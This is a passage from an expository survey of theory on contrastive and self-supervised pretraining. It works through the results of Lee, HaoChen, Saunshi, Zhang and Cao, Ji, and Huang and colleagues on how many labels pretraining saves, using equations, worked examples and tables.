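Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, apply the same kind of independence to another pretraining task, in which the network reconstructs a hidden part $x_2$ of the input from the visible part $x_1$. Suppose the images show deserts, forests or seas and the hidden part is the background colour. If the visible part tells us nothing more about the colour once we know the class $y$, the best reconstruction is

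$$\mathbb E[x_2\mid x_1]=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x_1)\,\mathbb E[x_2\mid y].$$

An image that is 80% likely to be desert and 20% likely to be forest gets a colour that is four parts sand to one part green. As long as no class's average colour is a linear combination of the others, a linear head can recover the class probabilities exactly from this mixture, however complicated the relationship between pixels and probabilities is. Labels are needed only to fit the head, and the excess risk is about $\sigma^2K/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.

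Exact independence is rare, so Lee and colleagues also allow an approximate version. To fill in the front of a building, it isn't enough to know that the picture shows a building, but the architectural style and the position of the windows might account for most of what remains. Let this extra hidden variable take $s$ values. If the learner keeps only the $Ks$ main directions of the representation, then, up to logarithms,

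$$\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;\sigma^2\frac{Ks}{n}+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2+\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2}{\beta^2}.$$

The term $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}^2$ is the average squared gap between the best reconstruction and the best one that uses only the probabilities of class and style. It is zero under exact independence. The term $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}^2$ is the error from imperfect pretraining, and $\beta$ is small when the hidden part contains little information about the class. More labels shrink the first term but not the other, because the encoder is frozen. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the other term may require fine-tuning.

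For a deep network, they compare the number of labels needed after pretraining with a standard upper bound for learning the whole function from labels, a comparison with the same weakness as in the work of Ge and colleagues. The comparison is firmer when the encoder is a linear function of fixed features. Ordinary least squares on 1,000 features has an actual excess risk of about $\sigma^2\cdot1{,}000/n$, and pretraining reduces this to $\sigma^2\cdot10/n$ for ten classes under exact independence. The risk is a hundred times smaller than with least squares, but not necessarily a hundred times smaller than with every method that uses only labels.

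In simulations with Gaussian clusters, the downstream error rose linearly with both $K$ and $\epsilon_{\text{CI}}$, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues also tested school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, where nothing enforces independence. They trained a network to fill in the face from the rim of the picture, froze the network, and fitted a linear model on top to predict the year. With a reduced set of labels, this did better than either a linear model or a ResNet-18 trained directly on the rim.

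### A graph of augmented images

Two crops of one photograph are far from independent given the class, because they share the same dog, lawn and light. They are independent given the original photograph, but using the photograph as the hidden variable makes these bounds useless, because the variable then has as many values as there are photographs. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, drop the independence assumption and assume instead that chains of small steps connect the images within a class.

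The *augmentation graph* has a node for every possible augmented image. The weight $w_{xx'}$ between two nodes is the probability that two independent augmentations of a random photograph produce $x$ and $x'$. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is close to zero. The weight between images of two bulldogs that look nothing alike may also be zero, but a sequence of images of intermediate bulldogs can link them. These intermediate images needn't be in the training set, because the graph covers the whole population of images.

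Let $w_x$ be the total weight at node $x$, and let $\bar A$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$. Spectral clustering, a classical way to find groups in a graph, computes the leading eigenvectors of this matrix and uses each node's entries as its coordinates. Nobody could do this directly for a graph with exponentially many nodes. HaoChen and colleagues show that an encoder does the equivalent if it minimises the *spectral contrastive loss*

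$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big].$$

To see why, look for the vectors $u_x$ of length $r$ whose inner products best reproduce $\bar A$, and write $u_x=\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$. The squared error is

$$\sum_{x,x'}\Big(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-u_x\cdot u_{x'}\Big)^2=\text{const}-2\sum_{x,x'}w_{xx'}\,f(x)\cdot f(x')+\sum_{x,x'}w_xw_{x'}\big(f(x)\cdot f(x')\big)^2 .$$

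Since $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of drawing $x$ and $x'$ as a positive pair and $w_xw_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing them independently, the last two sums are the two parts of the loss. By a standard theorem on matrix approximation, the best $u_x$ come from the $r$ leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The solution is unique only up to rotation, which a linear head can undo.

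### Four nodes and two classes

Take two dog views and two cat views, all equally common. A positive pair crosses between the classes with probability $a$, and views within a class are interchangeable. The matrix is

$$\bar A=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1-a&1-a&a&a\\1-a&1-a&a&a\\a&a&1-a&1-a\\a&a&1-a&1-a\end{pmatrix},$$

with entries 0.45 and 0.05 when $a=0.1$. The vector $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue 1, and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ has eigenvalue $1-2a=0.8$. The remaining two eigenvalues are 0.

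The second eigenvector is positive on dogs and negative on cats. An encoder with $r=2$ that minimises the loss maps both dog views to $(1,\,0.89)$ and both cat views to $(1,\,-0.89)$, up to rotation, so one label per class is enough to fit the head. With $r=1$, the encoder captures only the constant eigenvector, so all four views get the same representation. If $a$ rises to 0.5, the second eigenvalue drops to zero and the pairs no longer carry class information.

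The general guarantee uses the same idea. Let $\delta$ be the error rate of the best classifier that predicts a photograph's class from a single augmented view. In the example, a photograph produces a view of the wrong class with probability $\delta=0.053$, since $2\delta(1-\delta)=0.1$. The classifier's predictions seldom differ between the two views in a positive pair, so they vary little along heavy edges. The vector of predictions therefore lies mostly in the span of the leading eigenvectors. When all nodes are equally common, some linear head reproduces these predictions with an average squared error of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma_{r+1})$, where $\gamma_{r+1}$ is the largest eigenvalue that the representation omits. In the example, $\gamma_3=0$ and the bound is 0.053. The actual error is zero, because these predictions are a linear combination of the first two eigenvectors.

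For large graphs, HaoChen and colleagues replace the eigenvalue with a measure of how hard it is to cut the graph apart. Split the nodes into $i$ groups, compute the share of each group's weight that leads out of the group, and note the worst share. The number $\rho_i$ is the lowest worst share that any split achieves. In the four-node graph, $\rho_2=0.1$, from separating dogs and cats, but $\rho_3=0.55$, because a third group has to break up a class. If $r\ge2K$, the best linear head has an error of at most order

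$$\frac{\delta}{\rho_{\lfloor r/2\rfloor}^{2}},$$

ignoring logarithms. A class may consist of several disconnected clusters, such as breeds of dog, which the head then merges. But $r$ has to be more than twice the number of clusters for the bound to be useful.

With finite data, the bound gains a term for the $N$ unlabelled images and another for the $n$ labels. The label term doesn't depend on the complexity of the network, from which HaoChen and colleagues conclude that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed. They describe that number as linear in $r$, but their theorem caps the size of the head's weights at a value of at least $2(r+1)$, and the resulting term requires $n$ of order $K^2r^3$. With $K=10$ and $r=42$, the smallest dimension the theorem allows, an error term of 0.1 would take about 3 billion labels, even with the unspecified constant set to 1. The theorem is therefore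 more useful for showing that the label term doesn't depend on the network's complexity than for estimating how many labels are enough.

The assumption covers cases that Ge and colleagues' theorem leaves out, because it doesn't require widely separated clusters. HaoChen and colleagues consider Gaussian clusters whose points lie about 1 unit from their centre, while the centres may be much closer together, around 0.08 units in 1,000 dimensions, up to a constant. Clustering by distance fails in this setting, but adding a little random noise as the augmentation still gives a graph with the right clusters. With unlimited unlabelled data, the downstream error then shrinks as the dimension grows. Pretraining plausibly saves labels here, but HaoChen and colleagues don't prove a lower bound on the labels needed to train from scratch.

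### When two photographs share a view

Zhang and colleagues also replace independence with a graph, but their nodes are the original training images. Two images share an edge if augmentation can turn both into the same image. For instance, close crops of two cars might both show only a tyre. Zhang and colleagues assume that a path of such edges connects any two training images of the same class.

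Suppose pretraining brings the two members of every positive pair within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. If no path within a class needs more than $D$ steps, any two images in the class end up within about $D\varepsilon$, which controls the spread that independence used to control. With $a$ again the probability that a positive pair crosses classes, the result is

$$L_{\text{con}}-\Big(2+\frac{D\varepsilon}{2}\Big)D\varepsilon-4\sqrt a-\frac{e}{\sqrt M}\;\le\;L_{\text{class}}\;\le\;L_{\text{con}}+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt a+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

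Even if only 1% of pairs cross between classes, $4\sqrt a$ is 0.4. The earlier problem of converting this cross-entropy into an error rate also remains.

The guarantee no longer holds if the augmented views of different images do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe an encoder that gives all views of one image the same representation and spreads different images evenly over a sphere, regardless of class. This encoder minimises the contrastive loss, but a classifier trained on its representations does hardly better than guessing.

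Whether real training sets satisfy the assumption is doubtful. HaoChen and colleagues worked with the whole population precisely because two training images almost never share an augmented view, which leaves the graph on a finite training set nearly empty. When Zhang and colleagues examined CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they had to use a looser definition, drawing an edge when two views had similar representations in an already trained network. They then varied the strength of random cropping:

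| Share of the image that a crop keeps | Linear accuracy | Edges in the looser graph |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | almost none |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

Accuracy was highest where edges were plentiful and mostly stayed within a class. This supports the idea behind the theorem but doesn't verify the exact overlap that the proof uses.

They also turned the idea into a measure of encoder quality that needs no labels. After augmenting each image several times, they call a view confused if some view of another image lies closer to it than the farthest view of its own image. The measure is the share of unconfused views after pretraining divided by the share before. They use a ratio because very strong augmentation also produces a lot of overlap between classes, so overlap alone is a poor guide. A few extreme views can distort the result,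 but variants that use mean or median distances avoid this. Across CIFAR-10 encoders pretrained with different augmentations, the generalised measure correlated with linear accuracy at 0.954, compared with 0.905 for an older method that tests how well the encoder can predict image rotations. The measure also tracked accuracy on ImageNet.

In the same comparison, the contrastive loss stayed mostly between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Those encoders were trained with different augmentations, which makes their losses hard to compare, but a similar mismatch between loss and accuracy appears when the augmentation is fixed.

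### Equal loss, different accuracy

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that no theorem based only on the augmentations and the value of the loss can explain why contrastive learning works. In their main example, each input has $d$ coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the class depends on a weighted sum of the first few. The augmentation leaves those few unchanged and multiplies all the others by one random number between 0 and 1, so it weakens only the coordinates that don't affect the class.

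This augmentation never changes a coordinate's sign, so one can recover the original input from the signs of any augmented view, and views of different inputs never coincide. The augmentation graph therefore has $2^d$ disconnected pieces. Although the augmentation seems ideal, HaoChen and colleagues' theorem would require a representation of more than two million numbers for inputs with only 20 coordinates.

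An encoder can exploit this. Start with a good encoder that ignores the augmentation, shuffle the list of inputs, and give each input the representation that belonged to another. If all inputs are equally likely, the contrastive loss is exactly the same as before, because positive pairs still match and the overall spread of representations hasn't changed. The classes, however, are now scrambled. Saunshi and colleagues compared two such ideal encoders with trained ones:

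| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Ideal, spurious | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, the one with the worst contrastive loss had the best accuracy. A linear encoder can only weight the coordinates, not compute their signs. Putting weight on the rescaled coordinates gives the two members of a pair different representations, so the encoder does best to rely on the coordinates that matter. Overfitting doesn't explain this, since the argument holds with unlimited data.

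Saunshi and colleagues prove that when augmentations of different inputs never overlap, any guarantee that ignores the type of encoder is vacuous. In their experiments on images and text, different architectures and training algorithms also gave very different downstream results at similar contrastive losses. They conclude that augmentations in practice overlap too little for earlier theorems to explain why contrastive learning works. Similarly, according to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), if the data violate a diversity condition, the contrastive loss can't determine the geometry of the underlying hidden variables, even with unlimited data, unless the encoder's structure restricts the possible solutions.

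### Clusters the encoder can express

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, accept the objection and include the encoder in their theory. They count only the clusters the encoder can tell apart, which may be far fewer than the graph contains.

For a function $g$ and a cluster $S$, they define

$$Q_S(g)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]},$$

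where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair in $S$ and $x'$ is an independent draw from $S$. A value near zero means that $g$ splits the cluster into parts that positive pairs hardly ever connect. HaoChen and Ma require $Q_S(g)\ge\theta$ for every cluster and every $g$ that a permitted encoder with a linear head can compute. Some permitted encoder must also output exactly 1 in the coordinate for an input's own cluster and 0 in the others. They call clusters that meet both conditions *minimal implementable clusters*.

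The example of Saunshi and colleagues shows how much this changes. Suppose the class is the sign of the first coordinate, and we try to split a class further by the second coordinate, which the augmentation rescales. Both members of a pair have the same sign in that coordinate, so an encoder that can compute signs achieves $Q=0$ and splits the class. A linear encoder has to use the rescaled coordinate itself. The numerator of $Q$ is then $\tfrac16$, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and the denominator is $\tfrac23$, so $Q=\tfrac14$. Any other weighting of the rescaled coordinates gives the same value, so for a linear encoder with a constant term there are two clusters, whatever $d$ is.

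HaoChen and Ma then minimise a close relative of the spectral loss over the permitted encoders only, with $r$ equal to the number of implementable clusters. If positive pairs cross between clusters with probability at most $a$, some linear head has a squared error of at most

$$\frac{a}{\theta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-a},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. In the example $a=0$, so the error is zero with $r=2$, where the earlier theorem needed more than $2^{d+1}$ dimensions. A smaller representation also means fewer weights for the labels to determine. For cases where the label depends on several unchanged coordinates, HaoChen and Ma extend the theory and show that ReLU networks can handle them. They also devised a test for real networks, which found only a small number of implementable clusters for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

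However, the choice of $r$ is more delicate with a restricted encoder. Although extra dimensions didn't weaken the guarantee for an unrestricted encoder, a larger restricted representation may fill up with the wrong features and still omit the right ones, so the theorem fixes $r$ exactly. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best permitted encoder. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, weight decay made the same two-layer architecture much more accurate at almost the same loss, and explaining that difference requires analyzing training itself.

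## How gradient descent on a contrastive loss separates signal from noise

Two encoders with nearly the same contrastive loss can differ widely in accuracy, so explaining the difference requires tracking the weights during gradient descent. Zhang and Cao do this for SimCLR on their two-patch data. The signal patch, whose position is random, equals $y\mu$ for class $y=\pm1$. The noise patch $\xi$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction perpendicular to $\mu$. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\mathrm{SNR}=\|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt d)$.

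### The first steps of pretraining

The pretraining network is linear and has $2m$ filters. Each filter $w$ takes its inner product with both patches and adds the results, which gives $w\cdot z$ with $z=y\mu+\xi$. The position of the signal therefore no longer matters, and the data amount to two Gaussian clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The positive partner of $z$ is $\tilde z=y\mu+\tilde\xi$, which has the same class but fresh noise.

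Training starts from very small random filters, so all similarities are close to zero. The loss then gives each of the $N$ candidates (the true partner and the $N-1$ other inputs) a probability of about $1/N$. In this phase a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and temperature $\tau$ is almost linear in the filter:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;(I+A)\,w,\qquad A=\frac{\eta}{N^2\tau}\sum_{i}\sum_{i'\neq i}\big(z_i\tilde z_i^\top+\tilde z_iz_i^\top-z_iz_{i'}^\top-z_{i'}z_i^\top\big).$$

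If a filter responds to $z_i$, the positive terms add a little of $\tilde z_i$ to it, and vice versa. Over many pairs the noise averages out because $\xi_i$ and $\tilde\xi_i$ are independent, but the signal remains because both members of a pair have the same $y$ and $y^2=1$. The negative terms average to zero because the two classes cancel. For large $N$, the matrix $A$ is therefore close to $(2\eta/\tau)\,\mu\mu^\top$.

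Multiplying a vector by the same matrix again and again is the *power method*, a standard way to find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Here that eigenvector points almost along $\mu$. How closely depends on $N$. The average of $y_i\xi_i$ over $N$ inputs still has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/N}$, and dividing this by $\|\mu\|$ gives

$$\epsilon=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2}}.$$

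Zhang and Cao prove that, at low SNR and up to logarithmic factors, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is within a factor $1\pm\epsilon$ of $2\eta\|\mu\|^2/\tau$. No other eigenvalue exceeds $\epsilon/2$ times that value, and the part of the leading eigenvector perpendicular to $\mu$ has length at most $\epsilon$. The condition that $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ be large comes from this result.

The gap between eigenvalues matters because growth compounds. If the signal part of a filter grows by 10% per step and the fastest-growing noise direction by 1%, then after 50 steps the signal part is 117 times its original size, while the noise part is only 1.6 times.

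Zhang and Cao stop pretraining while the filters are still small enough for the linear approximation to hold. At that point all candidates have nearly equal probability, so the contrastive loss is close to its starting value of $\log N$. Transfer bounds require a low contrastive loss, but here the benefit comes entirely from the direction the filters have turned.

### Signal and noise compete during fine-tuning

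For fine-tuning, Zhang and Cao remove the fixed projection head that added the patches. They apply the activation $\max(0,u)^q$, with $q>2$, to each filter's response to each patch. They randomly assign half of the $2m$ filters to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The output is the average activation of the positive filters, summed over the two patches, minus the same sum for the negative filters. Gradient descent then trains the filters on the $n$ labelled inputs.

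Pretraining can't determine which cluster is the positive class, so some filters point towards $\mu$ and others towards $-\mu$. The proof requires at least one well-aligned filter pointing towards $\mu$ in the positive group and one towards $-\mu$ in the negative group. At least two fifths of the $m$ filters are well aligned in each direction, so with $m=40$, randomly assigning filters to the groups meets both requirements with probability at least 0.99997.

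To follow what happens next, Zhang and Cao adapt the *signal-noise decomposition* of Cao and colleagues, who devised it for training from scratch. It writes each filter as

$$w=w^{\perp}+\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2},$$

where $\xi_i$ is now the noise in labelled input $i$ and $w^\perp$ is perpendicular to the signal and to all these noise vectors. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the filter's response to the signal, and $\rho_i$ is approximately its response to the noise in input $i$. A network can fit the training labels with either. If it relies on the $\rho_i$, it has memorised the noise in each training input, which is no help on new ones.

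Early in fine-tuning, the coefficients of a filter that already responds to its own class grow roughly as

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}\approx c\,\|\mu\|^2\,\gamma^{\,q-1},\qquad \frac{d\rho_i}{dt}\approx \frac{c}{n}\,\|\xi_i\|^2\,\rho_i^{\,q-1}.$$

The noise has an extra factor of $1/n$ because $\xi_i$ occurs in only one input, whereas the signal occurs in all of them. On the other hand, at low SNR the noise vectors are longer and start with a larger response. Since $q-1$ is greater than 1, growth accelerates, and whichever coefficient takes off first fits the labels and leaves little gradient for the other. Starting from $\gamma_0$, the signal takes off after a time proportional to $1/(\|\mu\|^2\gamma_0^{q-2})$. The noise takes off after a time proportional to $n/(\|\xi_i\|^2\rho_0^{q-2})$. So the signal wins, up to constants and logarithms, if

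$$n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\cdot\Big(\frac{\gamma_0}{\rho_0}\Big)^{q-2}>1.$$

With random starting weights, $\gamma_0/\rho_0$ is about $\|\mu\|/\|\xi_i\|$, which is the SNR, so the condition becomes $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q>1$. This is Cao and colleagues' threshold for training from scratch. They also show that when $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is well below 1, the training loss still goes to zero, but the signal coefficients stay near their tiny starting values.

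Pretraining changes the ratio $\gamma_0/\rho_0$. Take $q=3$, an SNR of 0.1 and ten labels, so that $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.1$. The signal needs a starting ratio above 10, but random weights give 0.1. Pretraining must therefore raise the ratio a hundredfold, which takes about 50 steps at 10% growth per step. A lower SNR requires longer pretraining, but the number of steps grows only logarithmically, and $n$ can stay logarithmic too. At $q=2$ the exponent would be zero and, in this approximation, the starting ratio wouldn't matter. The benefit therefore depends on the accelerating growth that $q>2$ produces.

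A logarithmic number of labels is nearly the minimum, because every learner needs at least one label to tell which cluster is which class. In the abstract of their 2026 AISTATS conference paper, Zhang and Cao describe the result as a precise characterisation of the label complexity. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, they claimed only good performance under certain conditions on the number of labels.

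### Forty labels in 400 dimensions

Zhang and Cao tested the theory on synthetic data with $d=400$, $\sigma=2$, $\|\mu\|=10$ and $q=3$. They pretrained on $N=250$ unlabelled inputs and fine-tuned on $n=40$ labelled ones. The relevant quantities are

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| SNR | $10/(2\sqrt{400})=0.25$ |
| $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$, for training from scratch | 0.625 |
| $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, for pretraining | 15.6 |

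They plot the losses on 400 test inputs but give no numerical values. They describe the test loss after pretraining as much smaller than that of the network trained from scratch on the same 40 labels.

They found the same pattern in a second experiment based on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Digit images served as the signal, and the added Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 200, where pixel values normally go up to 255. They used 200 unlabelled and 40 labelled inputs. The experiment still uses the two-patch model, with a realistic-looking signal vector, so it doesn't test whether the theory holds for the variation among real handwritten digits.

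The eigenvalue argument accounts well for the synthetic result. In units of $\eta/\tau$, the signal's eigenvalue is about 200, while the largest eigenvalue from the noise alone is about 18 by random-matrix theory. The cosine of the angle between the leading eigenvector and $\mu$ is about 0.98. A filter in that direction responds about 28 times as strongly to the signal as to the noise in a typical labelled input, compared with 0.25 times for a random filter. The quantity that must exceed 1 rises from 0.625 to about 70.

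The theorems don't cover this experiment, however. They require a dimension $d$ of at least order $N^4$, which is 3.9 billion here, while the experiment uses 400. Other parts of the condition can be even stricter. With $q=3$, an SNR of 0.1 and ten labels, $d$ would have to be about $10^{14}$. The experiment suggests that much of this requirement is an artefact of the proof. The failure result doesn't apply either, because it leaves a band around the threshold of 1 undecided, and the value of 0.625 for training from scratch is too close to that threshold.

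### Could unlabelled data have done this without contrast?

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most. In the summed inputs $z=y\mu+\xi$, the variance along $\mu$ is 100 in the experiment, against 4 in every other direction. PCA needs neither positive pairs nor augmentation. A standard formula for such *spiked covariance* data gives the squared cosine between $\mu$ and the direction that PCA finds:

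$$\cos^2\theta\;\approx\;\frac{1-\dfrac{1}{N\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^4}}{1+\dfrac{1}{N\,\mathrm{SNR}^2}}.$$

If $N\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is below 1, PCA does not find the signal. Zhang and Cao's conditions put it far above 1, so PCA only needs $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be large, as SimCLR does. With the experiment's 250 unlabelled inputs, PCA reaches a cosine of about 0.97. SimCLR also had a partner for each input. Given all 500 vectors without the pairing, PCA reaches 0.98, the same as SimCLR.

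In this model, the theorem shows that unlabelled data helps, but not that contrastive learning has any advantage over PCA. The negative pairs contribute almost nothing during the phase that the proof covers, because their terms in $A$ average to zero. Positive pairs carry information about the class, as an extreme case of the augmentation overlap that Zhang and colleagues assume, but PCA finds the same direction without that information. *How does semi-supervised learning with pseudo-labelers work?* gives a related result for a two-layer convolutional network pretrained on guessed labels instead of pairs. A linear head then reaches near-zero test loss with very few true labels, while standard supervised training in the same setting is stuck at a constant test loss.

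The labelled inputs hold more information than gradient descent on this network extracts from them. For example, a simple rule is to multiply each labelled $z_i$ by its label, average the results, and classify a new input by the sign of its inner product with that average. With the experiment's 40 labels, the class contributes $\pm100$ to the inner product and the noise has a standard deviation of about 13, so the rule almost never errs. With one label, it is right 89% of the time.

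The same holds wherever Zhang and Cao's theorem applies. Under the one-label rule, the signal contributes $\sqrt d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ standard deviations of the noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires $d\ge N^4$ and $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2\ge1$, so the contribution is at least $N$ standard deviations. The earlier comparison with Kou and colleagues' ReLU network gave the same result for one choice of numbers. Pretraining does help gradient descent overcome a bad start on a particular network, but in this model one label is always enough for a better-chosen learner.

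### Noise that is stronger in some directions

PCA performs as well as contrastive learning in Zhang and Cao's model because the noise is equally strong in all directions perpendicular to the signal. In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) drop that condition and prove that contrastive learning then has an advantage. Their inputs are $x=Uz+\xi$, where $z$ holds $r$ hidden factors, the columns of $U$ span the signal directions, and the noise $\xi$ has a different variance in each coordinate. They compare a linear contrastive encoder with a linear *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its input to $r$ numbers and reconstruct it. A linear autoencoder finds the same directions as PCA, as does a linear version of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce artificial data that resemble the real data.

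Suppose one hidden factor has variance 10 and is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates. The noise has variance 1 in every coordinate except one, where it has variance 20. PCA picks the noisiest coordinate because its variance is larger than the signal's. An autoencoder has to do the same to reconstruct the input as accurately as possible.

The contrastive encoder uses *random masking*, which assigns each coordinate of an input to the first or second view by a coin toss and fills the remaining places in each view with zeros. Because the two views never contain the same coordinate, their average product includes $x_jx_k$ for $j\neq k$ but never $x_j^2$. In effect, the encoder performs PCA on a covariance matrix whose diagonal is set to zero. Noise that is independent across coordinates appears only on the diagonal, so on average it disappears. The signal also loses its diagonal entries, but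 in the example each is only $10/1{,}000=0.01$, so its leading eigenvalue falls from 10 to 9.99.

Ji and colleagues measure the error by a distance between the learned and the true signal directions, with a maximum of $\sqrt r$. When $N>d$, the noise is strong enough and the signal is spread over many coordinates, they prove

$$\text{contrastive error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r^{3/2}\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac{dr}{N}},\qquad \text{autoencoder error}\;\ge\;c\sqrt r,$$

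with $c$ a positive constant. The first term on the left is the price of deleting part of the signal, and more data don't reduce it. The lower bound on the right holds however many unlabelled inputs the autoencoder has. Masking its inputs doesn't help, because it reconstructs each view separately and so never compares one with the other.

This separation between the two ways of pretraining carries over to downstream classification. The best linear head on the autoencoder's representation keeps a constant excess error when the number of factors is bounded, while the excess error for contrastive learning shrinks with the bound above. Both results concern the best possible head, so they don't establish how many downstream labels are needed to train one, and Ji and colleagues don't compare either method with training from scratch.

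Same-class pairs with fresh noise would also overcome uneven noise. Because the two noise vectors are independent, the average of $z\tilde z^\top$ is $\mu\mu^\top$ whatever the covariance of the noise. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) assumes only that an input's partner is more likely than usual to come from the same cluster, and allows noise that is stronger in some directions. InfoNCE still finds the best low-dimensional subspace, matching linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that uses the cluster label of every input. In Zhang and Cao's model, wrong-class partners weaken the signal but don't change its direction. If a fraction $a$ of partners come from the wrong class, the average becomes $(1-2a)\mu\mu^\top$, so more pairs are needed.

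### Which features survive the augmentation

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study the effect of masking on ReLU networks. Each input combines a *sparse* signal, made up of a few features from a large collection, with *dense* noise. If two views of an input share the same noise, the network can easily recognise the pair by matching that noise, and so can learn spurious dense features. Wen and Li use a form of random masking, which they compare to cropping, that gives the two views disjoint sets of coordinates. A sparse feature leaves traces in both sets, but noise in one set doesn't help predict noise in the other. The augmentation therefore determines whether the network learns the desired features or the noise.

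Zhang and Cao describe the learning task in this analysis as very specific and its optimisation algorithm as slightly non-standard. Their own analysis uses ordinary gradient descent, but with a linear pretraining network and an augmentation that already replaces the noise. Ji and colleagues' masks are closer to what practitioners do, since they can be applied without knowing the class, but they remove only noise that is independent across coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a patch of grass would still appear in both views.

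For natural images, *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* derives the best filters of certain convolutional networks from the augmentation and the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset. These filters are sinusoids that partially *whiten* the image, reducing the differences in strength between frequencies. In experiments with several datasets and augmentations, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent also learned sinusoids in their first layer. This analysis gives a more realistic account of the features that contrastive learning selects, but it does not cover how many labels they save.

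### An augmentation that keeps the noise

Huang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning*, study augmentation that hardly changes the noise. Their data again have a signal patch and a noise patch, but the positive partner's noise is $\xi$ plus a small disturbance instead of a fresh draw. The encoder uses ReLU activations without the adjustable bias that Wen and Li's analysis depends on. Negatives always come from the other class, so choosing them requires labels.

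They prove that when $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant order, gradient descent drives the contrastive loss close to zero but memorises noise, and the downstream error stays at a constant level. They then replace the augmented partner with an input from a second *modality*, such as a caption for an image. This input shares the class but has independent noise and a signal at least 2.66 times as long. The pretraining loss again goes to zero, and now the downstream error does too.

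The growth rates in the proof explain the difference. A given filter responds to the signal in only about half of the inputs, because the signal has the wrong sign in the rest. In suitable units, the noise coefficients grow at a rate of about 1 and the signal coefficient at about $\tfrac12N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. If the second modality has a signal $C$ times as long, the two encoders reinforce each other and the signal's rate rises by a factor of $C$. For $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=1$ and $C=2.66$, the signal's rate is about 1.3, just enough for the signal to overtake the noise.

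In their synthetic experiment, Huang and colleagues used 100 training inputs with $d=2{,}000$, noise of standard deviation 1 and a signal of length 5. These values make $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=1.25$ and the signal's growth rate 0.6. With one modality, accuracy stayed around 50% on test data with a weaker signal of length 2. Adding a second modality with a signal of length 15 raised the growth rate to 1.9 and accuracy to nearly 100%.

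These rates also suggest that a single modality would succeed once $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ passed about 2, so the failure may be due to too little unlabelled data rather than to single-modality contrastive learning in general. Even with the unlabelled inputs in this experiment, the spiked covariance formula implies that PCA on the summed patches would reach a cosine of 0.73 with the signal, which is enough to classify about 93% of the test inputs correctly. The contrastive encoder did worse because its augmentation left the noise in place and its activation allowed individual filters to fit the noise in individual inputs.

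Huang and colleagues also compared the methods on ColoredMNIST, in which the colour of a digit is a misleading clue. Colour mostly agrees with the class in training, and the association is reversed in the test set. They report:

| Pretraining | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 88.43% | 12.68% |
| Images and text | 87.77% | 82.13% |

The gap is large, but the experiment modelled the text with an ideal language encoder that outputs the colour and digit directly. The text therefore supplied class labels during pretraining, which may account for much of the gain. Real captions are less complete and contain irrelevant material.

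### Adding labels to the contrastive loss

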